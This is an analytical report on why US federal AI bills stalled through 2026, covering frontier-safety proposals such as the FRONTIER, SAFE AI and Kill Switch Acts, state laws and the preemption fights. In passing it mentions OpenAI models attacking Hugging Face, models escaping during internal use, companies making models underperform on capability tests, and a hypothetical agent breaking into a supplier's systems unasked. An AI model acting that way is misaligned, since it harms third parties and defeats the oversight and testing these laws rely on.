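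By August 2026, ten measures had passed only one chamber, and most were modest. Apart from the next year's defence bill, the House had passed seven. Four concerned small businesses or the agency that serves them, one would require yearly assessments of how terrorists use generative AI, and one would test AI in product-safety work. The seventh, the KIDS Act, includes rules for chatbots that children use.

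### Is one law in 190 unusual?

About 1.4% of the bills introduced in a recent Congress become law. If each of 150 AI bills had that chance, independently of the others, about two would be expected to become law (150 × 0.014). Each would have a 98.6% chance of failing, so the chance that all of them failed would be 0.986^150, or about 12%. The Brennan Center's count of zero could therefore occur by chance even if Congress treated AI bills like any others.

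The bills' chances are linked, because many are House and Senate versions of one proposal or competing solutions to the same problem, and they depend on the same few committee chairs. If the 150 bills came in 50 groups of three that always passed or failed together, the expected number of laws would still be about two, but the chance that none passed would rise to 0.986^50, or 49%. Members also merge bills. The American Leadership in AI Act combines more than 20 earlier proposals but would count as one law if it passed.

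The 1.4% is probably also too high for substantial bills, because it includes easy ones such as those that name post offices. If a substantial bill has half that chance of becoming law, even 150 independent bills would all fail about 35% of the time. For these reasons, the lack of AI statutes is weak evidence that Congress has a special preference for minimal rules.

In a poster, Khan and colleagues argue that AI bills do worse than average, reporting that 4.23% reached a final outcome, compared with 6.25% of all bills. The gap is about three bills in 150, and the poster's formula and counts actually give 2.7% for AI bills, not 4.23%. Three passed bills out of 150 is 2%, slightly above the usual rate of enactment.

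Comparing AI bills with each other would be more informative, because bills that restrict companies should do worse than the rest if Congress objected to binding rules. Steptoe puts 37 of its 192 entries under restrictions on developers and deployers, and only one of these, the KIDS Act, had passed a chamber. Of the other 155, ten had passed at least one chamber, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act. These rates, 2.7% and 6.5%, fit a preference for light rules. But with only eleven successes, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about a third of the time. The category is also imperfect, since at least two of the 37 would loosen rules.

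State legislatures have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. The Consumer Federation of America cites a database in which governors had signed 219 of the 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, or 21%. States pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does on most subjects, which suggests that it is unusually hard to pass laws in Congress. The state laws are also evidence that AI is not too complicated for legislators.

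### Why bills without much opposition fail

Procedure can hold up uncontroversial bills as well as controversial ones. The CREATE AI Act would give researchers and students access to computing power and data, and would put no duties on AI companies. Senate Commerce approved it in July 2024 and House Science did so that September, but it did not become law. House Science approved it again in June 2026, 29 to 0 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). None of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved that summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

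Bills that would help AI companies have stalled too. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let developers apply for waivers from some federal rules, and Lummis's RISE Act would protect some developers from lawsuits. According to Steptoe's August list, neither had moved past introduction, although Cruz chaired a powerful committee and the White House was sympathetic to deregulation. Since there was no general federal AI law, a Congress that passes almost nothing leaves companies with minimal federal rules, whatever its members want.

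Committee jurisdiction is one cause, because a broad bill covers subjects that may belong to different committees. The American Leadership in AI Act went to seven House committees, according to the American Action Forum. Members can avoid this by writing a narrow bill for a single committee, but that limits what the bill can do. The House Science Committee oversees federal research funding and technical standards, so its bills tend to focus on those subjects. Of the ten June 2026 measures that Roll Call described, several would create voluntary guidelines or programmes, and others would fund education and research. The bills that advance may therefore look light-touch partly because of which committee wrote them.

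Chairs also control what members discuss. At the same meeting, Representative Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to withdraw a bill if she offered an amendment about the effects of data centres on communities. She did not offer the amendment.

House leaders did not bring the eleven bills to the floor, evidently because they had other priorities. Lack of time is a poor explanation, since the House's fast procedure allows 40 minutes of debate per bill and all eleven would have taken a little over seven hours. They would have needed two-thirds support, but most of those from the House Science Committee had passed committee unanimously. Some details were also unsettled. The bill to put CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into law would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but he withdrew it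 and left the question until the bill was ready for the floor.

When a senator objects to passing a bill by unanimous consent, the bill isn't defeated, but its supporters have to find floor time. The bill may have to go through cloture, which can take days, and leaders can spare that time for only a few bills. Senator Deb Fischer's objection stopped two of the election bills in July 2024, after they had cleared committee. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

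*AI Legislative Update* (2025) reports that the Senate used budget reconciliation to pass a large budget bill 51 to 50 in July 2025. Reconciliation is a procedure for taxes and spending, so it is poorly suited to requiring safety tests.

When a sponsor wants a bill that can become law, the president can stop it before a committee considers it, without vetoing it or explaining why. In 2026 Cruz was preparing a package of AI bills, and had said that he wanted legislation with "a real chance of passing into law". IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that he probably needed the administration's approval before bringing the package to his committee.

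The counts make it hard to tell whether procedure or opposition stopped a bill, because a bill that a chair never schedules appears as "introduced" whether the chair was busy or disliked it. Some leaders didn't want one large AI law. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the House's AI task force in 2024, said they did not envision a catchall bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress tech plate is full with little time at the table* (2024).

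### Privacy and social media

Privacy and social-media bills have mostly failed too. In April 2024 the Democrat who chaired Senate Commerce and the Republican who chaired House Energy and Commerce agreed on a draft national privacy law, the American Privacy Rights Act. Despite their support, Congress had still not passed it by January 2026, according to PYMNTS.

The Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms do more to protect children, came closer to becoming law. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024. House Energy and Commerce advanced it that September, according to Tech Policy Press' *September 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024), but it died in the House, and its sponsors had to start again in 2025. Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (2025) reported that Senate Commerce had not taken it up by that July. Cruz remained committed to it despite a dispute with its sponsor,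 Marsha Blackburn, over an unrelated AI deal.

These cases make it less likely that Congress has treated AI with unusual restraint. But large technology companies had reasons to oppose many of these bills too, so procedure alone may not explain why they failed. The CREATE AI Act is better evidence for the procedural explanation, because no company had an obvious reason to oppose it.

Congress can still act against a technology company when House and Senate leaders make it a priority. In April 2024 it passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The law was harsher than most of the AI bills that stalled. But it targeted a Chinese company, and leaders attached it to a foreign-aid package they were determined to pass.

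## What happened to the bills on frontier-model safety

By December 2026 no frontier safety bill had passed either chamber of Congress. Members had proposed licences, compulsory testing, audits and shutdown switches, and their proposals had become much more detailed since 2023. Opposition to safety duties stopped some bills, and the dispute over state law held up others. Some came too late in a Congress to pass.

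### Licences, forums and a roadmap, 2023 to 2024

The first major proposal, and one of the strictest, was a short framework for a law published in September 2023 by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. A new independent body would license and audit companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. People harmed by AI would be able to sue, and companies could not defend themselves with Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. CSIS recalls that OpenAI once openly supported licensing powerful frontier models. Sam Altman did so in May 2023 before a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley.

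At the May hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Other critics expected licences to protect large companies from competition. A $20 million licence, for example, would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. This objection is weaker for frontier models, because few small companies can afford to train one.

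Hawley and Blumenthal never turned the whole framework into a bill, so no committee could vote on it. They introduced the Section 230 part as a separate bill. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, Ted Cruz objected.

Meanwhile, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums with executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. At the first, he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, though they hadn't agreed on what that role should be. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. They asked committees to work out when a model should need testing before release, but proposed no regulator, threshold or penalty. Schumer had announced the project in June 2023, and less than eight months of that Congress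 remained when the roadmap appeared.

One bill with binding duties did leave committee. John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. Companies whose AI systems made decisions about things like jobs or loans would have had to send reports to the Commerce Department. For the riskiest uses, such as running critical infrastructure, companies would have had to certify that they met federal standards, and the department could have fined violators. Because these duties depended on how a system was used rather than how powerful it was, this was not really a frontier safety bill.

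The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024. Its chair, Maria Cantwell, preferred to build up government testing and voluntary standards. The committee approved her bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law the same day. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, but neither bill got a floor vote before the Congress ended.

In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill for federal review of frontier models that might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Only about two weeks of the Congress remained, and Romney was retiring.

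### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have created a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories and is used to handling secrets. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have had to take part and hand over information on request. A developer that released a model without complying would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day.

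The bill required testing but set no minimum score for models. Officials would first collect evidence, then recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. This partly addresses the concern that it is too early to know what to require, since the programme would produce the missing measurements. Opponents could reply that the recommendations might be drastic, because the senators asked officials to consider even nationalisation as a way to manage superintelligence.

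The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, and stayed there. Cruz had objected to the senators' liability bill and was promoting waivers from federal rules, so he probably opposed this one on its merits, though a chair doesn't have to give a reason for leaving a bill alone. Solender reported that the pair were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

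### The Great American AI Act draft, June 2026

The bill that came closest to a workable compromise started in the House. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte said he wanted a clear federal framework that would promote innovation, protect Americans from new risks and keep the country in the lead (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

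The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Outside auditors would have examined leading developers twice a year. The draft also covered many other subjects, including cybersecurity, education and the disclosure of mass layoffs linked to AI. In exchange for the new federal duties, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

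House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, labour and civil society groups also opposed it. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption.

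Many safety advocates liked the federal duties but objected to how much state law the draft would override. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard should protect people "at least as much as it preempts". The legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written". A federal law can contain good duties and still leave people less safe if it removes better state protections.

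### What the FRONTIER Act would have required

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier provisions in seven weeks, dropped most of the rest and introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, with the money measured over the previous three years:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a report on each new model when it releases it and report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
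- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. In addition, it must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

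If a company commits in its framework to testing each model for one week, an auditor checks that it did so, while a verifier judges whether a week is long enough. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, likens the auditor's job to checking that a student's essay is complete and the verifier's to judging whether its arguments are good.

Verification would work as follows:

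1. The Commerce Department licenses a verifier after reviewing its methods, expertise and independence from the AI industry.
2. The company picks a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models that only employees use.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the government at the same time, with any changes it recommends.
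4. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
5. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the risk's probability and size. A model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. At a 3% chance, the expected damage would be $30 billion and the model would fail. Someone who thinks no company should take a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would find this standard too weak.

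A verifier could not order a company to accept its recommendations. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting them, though the Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action was mandatory. A company that broke its other duties could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

The bill also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, so restrictions could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding.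 The company could demand a hearing and later go to court. Disobeying an order carried a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully faced up to ten years in prison.

If the company that wants to release its flaw-finding model in 30 days were in the top tier, it would have to publish its risk assessments by the release date, and its verifier could warn the government before then. But the company could still release the model on day 30 unless the Secretary stepped in.

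The same section would have limited the president by making these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that preferred to deal with companies case by case would have gained a clear legal power but lost some flexibility.

### What each version did to state law

| Version | State laws overridden | For how long |
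|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Three years |
| July bill, H.R. 9925 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Trahan's revised version | No stronger state laws | Does not apply |

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The override in the July bill is permanent but covers fewer subjects, though some accounts mistakenly describe it as the three-year version. Section 9 of the July bill explicitly preserves states' power to pass general laws, protect children, set rules for their own use of AI and regulate the companies and people who use AI systems.

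For example, suppose a state required developers to reveal which copyrighted books they had used in training. The June draft would probably have overridden that law because it regulates development, but the July bill would not have, because the disclosure is unrelated to catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the July bill would also have let a state require developers to build in a shutdown switch, since a switch is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

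The July wording left unclear whether the bill would block existing state laws or only new ones. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. King reads this as a limit on new state laws, but the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names three existing laws as targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. "New" could refer to laws passed after the federal act, or to any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently wanted to reach existing laws, but a court might have had to decide whether their wording did so.

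Timing was also a problem. The override would have taken effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but companies would have had at least a year to publish a safety framework. A state could therefore have lost its framework law at least a year before a federal requirement replaced it. The requirement to hire a verifier would have started even later, a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client.

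Parshall (2026), in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, also warned that nothing in the bill tied its override of state laws to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban on similar state laws might survive.

### Objections to the July bill, and the sponsors' replies

The rewrite won over many of the June draft's critics. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he expected it to be difficult to pass. Encode AI, a safety advocacy group, thought it was "meaningfully better" but that important issues remained. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. These comments come from *What They're Saying* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), a collection that the sponsors published to promote the bill. They are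 therefore not a fair sample of opinion, but the reservations are more telling because they appear in promotional material.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, was more critical of the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. Parshall found that the June draft had strong whistleblower protections and the July bill had none. The new incident-reporting system would accept reports from the public, so an employee could use it, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing that employee afterwards.

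Other critics worried that the bill would miss some dangerous companies. A developer needed both high revenue and high spending to enter the upper tiers. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI but sold nothing yet would have only the lightest duties, however capable its models. King wanted either revenue or spending to be enough. King and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also pointed out that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP would need 3 × 10^25 and fall outside the law.

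To enforce the law, the bill created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation. Parshall noted that the bill gave the office no money and no power to investigate incidents. He compared this unfavourably with aviation, where one system collects confidential reports and a separate board with legal powers investigates crashes.

People who generally oppose regulation could object to the burden. Each year, a top-tier company would have faced at least two verification reports and one compliance audit, and normally four summaries of the risks from models it used internally. It would also have had to publish a report for every new model. Opponents could also argue that licensed verifiers would in effect create a licensing system, but this argument is weaker because no verifier could veto a release.

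The sponsors answered that they had aimed the bill at very few companies. Parshall estimated that about five would fall in the top tier. Obernolte said in a statement republished by Capitol Releases that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". His cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform standards to different rules in every state (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill as "light-touch", which suggests that some people wary of regulation will accept binding duties if private experts rather than officials work out the details.

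The main weakness of verification is that companies choose and pay their verifiers. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer would want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, but a developer might want one known to be lenient. The bill guarded against this mainly by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence, for example if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe. The bill also gave verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, which would encourage experts to take on the work but remove one reason to do it carefully.

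### How the compromise came apart

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and it went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science. After OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a markup in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action after the referral on 23 July.

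House leaders, including Speaker Mike Johnson, had little enthusiasm for binding rules. Thune, now Senate majority leader, was more receptive.

Meanwhile, a coalition of safety groups asked for more in a letter to Thune and Schumer on 16 September (ARI, 2026). Its three minimum demands were binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that let states go further. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to the Institute for Family Studies on the right, and included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

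The July bill met the letter's demand for audits and part of its demand for standards, but not its demand on state law. Officials would have written minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each company would still have chosen much of the content. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the letter, also backed the FRONTIER Act (Capitol Releases), so not every signatory made its support conditional on the demands. A sponsor said in the same release that Congress was in "a race against the clock".

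Anthropic offered lawmakers an alternative bill, and Politico published a leaked draft of it on 16 October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, followed by the text. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version would not override stronger state laws. It still relied on independent verifiers and let the government block dangerous models, but it contained no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

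The change on preemption is the most likely reason for the split. Obernolte had made a national framework with limits on state law central to both earlier versions. Trahan also had less need to compromise by then, because Democrats had won control of the next Congress. Other changes to the bill may also have mattered, and the talks might still bring Obernolte back.

### The proposals of late 2026

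| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties and powers | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Independent verification; government can block dangerous models | Text published, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Independent verification; government approval before release | Announced for introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; limits on capability growth; liability | Discussion draft |
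| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | Introduced on 23 July |
| New Thune-Klobuchar measure | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Not yet public | Text unreleased |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which an independent organisation first evaluates a model and the company then needs the government's approval to release it. The difference from the FRONTIER Act matters most when officials are slow. If an overworked regulator did nothing for 90 days, a company could sell its model the whole time under the FRONTIER Act, but not under the MONITOR Act.

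In September Schiff had called for independent monitors inside every frontier company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He argued that Congress had already failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves.

**Embedded evaluators.** The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline of the bill on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's summary (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

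Testing before internal use would cover a period that testing before sale misses. If a company runs a model internally for four months before selling it, a test at the time of sale comes four months after the model could first have escaped or helped to build its successor. Embedded evaluators could examine it at the start. They would also depend less on the company's goodwill than a verifier it had hired. But officials who work in a company's offices every day may come to share its views, and the government would have to recruit experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

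**Limits on capability growth.** According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address how fast AI improves. Under the bill, CAISI, the government's testing centre, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how quickly its models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them.

Suppose a company's last model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its limit allowed training computation to double each year. A year later, its next model could use up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but if the company's methods also became twice as efficient, the new model would be as good as one trained with the old methods and four times the old computation. A limit on abilities would avoid this problem, but officials would need a reliable way to measure abilities, and companies would have a reason to make their models score badly on the tests.

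CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve AI without people directing the work.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, a shop might ask an AI agent to find a missing delivery, and the agent, without being told to, might break into a supplier's computers and do $40 million of damage. Under ordinary negligence law, the supplier would generally have to show that somebody had been careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the developer's systems. Under the Act, the developer would be liable even though neither it nor the shop had intended the break-in. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to prevent such accidents, including ones that no regulator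 had thought of.

**Shutdown switches.** The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). This is relatively easy when a model runs only in the developer's own data centres, but much harder once someone has stolen a copy or the developer has let the public download the model.

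The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill in June 2027, companies would have until December 2028 to comply, and by then the most capable models would probably be several generations newer.

Other members proposed narrower and more drastic measures. A House bill from June would have required developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed giving developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*). On 23 September Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create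 a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

### Why the bills stopped

Opposition to binding duties on AI companies is best documented in the Senate. Cruz openly objected to the liability bill in 2023, and Republicans blocked the two safety bills in September 2026. A senator may object to unanimous consent only to get debate or amendments, so even these cases don't prove that the objectors would have voted against the bills. Opposition probably also explains why the 2025 testing bill stalled, because the chairman who left it in committee had reasons to dislike it.

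Preemption of state law caused most of the visible loss of support for Obernolte and Trahan's project. Bullock and Steinhauser supported much of the June draft's safety content but opposed the draft because it overrode state laws. Much of that opposition softened after the sponsors narrowed the override, but the bill lost its Republican lead sponsor once Trahan removed the override of stronger state laws. A majority might support frontier-model duties in principle but be impossible to assemble, because the concession that attracts one group drives away another.

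Even so, preemption can't fully explain why the July bill never advanced. It had sponsors from both parties and support from several safety groups, and Republican leaders could have scheduled a markup to resolve the remaining issues. Johnson's preference for voluntary measures is a plausible reason they did not.

There is less evidence that committees fought over these bills. The FRONTIER Act needed the attention of two committees, which can cause delay, but its sponsors had already cut the June draft mainly to the parts concerning the Commerce Department. Nobody on either committee seems to have publicly blamed the other.

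Lack of time is enough to explain what happened to Romney's bill, and would also explain the failure of the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts if they lapse in January 2027. It is a weaker explanation for the FRONTIER Act, which had more than five months, although members spent much of that time in recess or campaigning. The 2024 Thune-Klobuchar bill also had five months after leaving committee. Thune, who wrote it, and Schumer, who controlled the floor, led their parties' efforts on AI and had some reason to want a vote, but they evidently had other priorities.

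## The attempts to override state AI laws

The dispute over state law that divided Obernolte and Trahan was a year old when they published their draft in June 2026. By then, Republican leaders had tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill and an executive order, but had not removed any state's frontier safety law. The disputed laws are milder than one would expect from the argument about them, partly because California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024.

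### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. CSIS notes that it would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power.

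If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones. Our imagined company, whose model finds exploitable flaws in common software, might have faced a lawsuit for releasing it without good safeguards.

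Some of the most prominent objections to SB 1047 from Congress came from Democrats. In August 2024 eight of California's House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They argued that it relied on tests and federal guidance that did not exist yet, and that it focused on hypothetical disasters while neglecting present harms such as deepfakes. They also feared that developers would stop publishing models for others to download and modify. Nancy Pelosi called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. Opponents of the bill did not necessarily oppose all frontier regulation, and Peters cosponsored the FRONTIER Act two years later.

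Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He doubted that a model's size was a good guide to its danger, and objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. But he rejected leaving the subject to Washington, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act, so long as it rested on evidence. He then commissioned a report from experts, which was published in June 2025 and emphasised transparency.

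### What SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 require

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the veto, legislators in several states shifted from liability towards transparency. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None includes SB 1047's shutdown switch.

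California's SB 53, also by Wiener, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Any covered developer must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

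New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. They then removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and, according to CSIS, has no whistleblower protections.

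Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. This goes further than the final California and New York laws, which only require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

These laws are closer to light-touch regulation than to licensing, since companies still choose their release dates. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine would be 0.02% of revenue. Fines probably influence companies less than the requirement to put promises in writing, which customers, journalists and courts can then hold them to.

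### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, though it spared laws that treat AI like any other technology. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it. If she had voted no, the bill would have failed, so its passage is poor evidence that most of the House wanted the moratorium.

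Republicans were using budget reconciliation to avoid needing 60 votes in the Senate. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a part of a reconciliation bill that has little to do with the budget, and keeping that part then takes 60 votes. The moratorium on state AI laws was clearly open to such a challenge. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote it so that states would have to comply with the moratorium to get federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme.

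Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, later narrowed the condition to $500 million of new money. Split equally among the 50 states, that is $10 million each, which a state like California could easily refuse. But Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered the roughly $42 billion already in the programme. That averages about $850 million a state, which far fewer could afford to give up.

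The proposal divided both parties and produced what Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025) calls "strange political bedfellows". Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium, while a group of Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked the Senate to remove it.

On 29 June Cruz agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Those laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company could have challenged many of them in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only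 Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

### How to read the 99 to 1 vote

The vote is good evidence that the Senate had no majority for a long ban on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. It is much weaker evidence of how many senators wanted AI regulation, because they voted the same way for different reasons.

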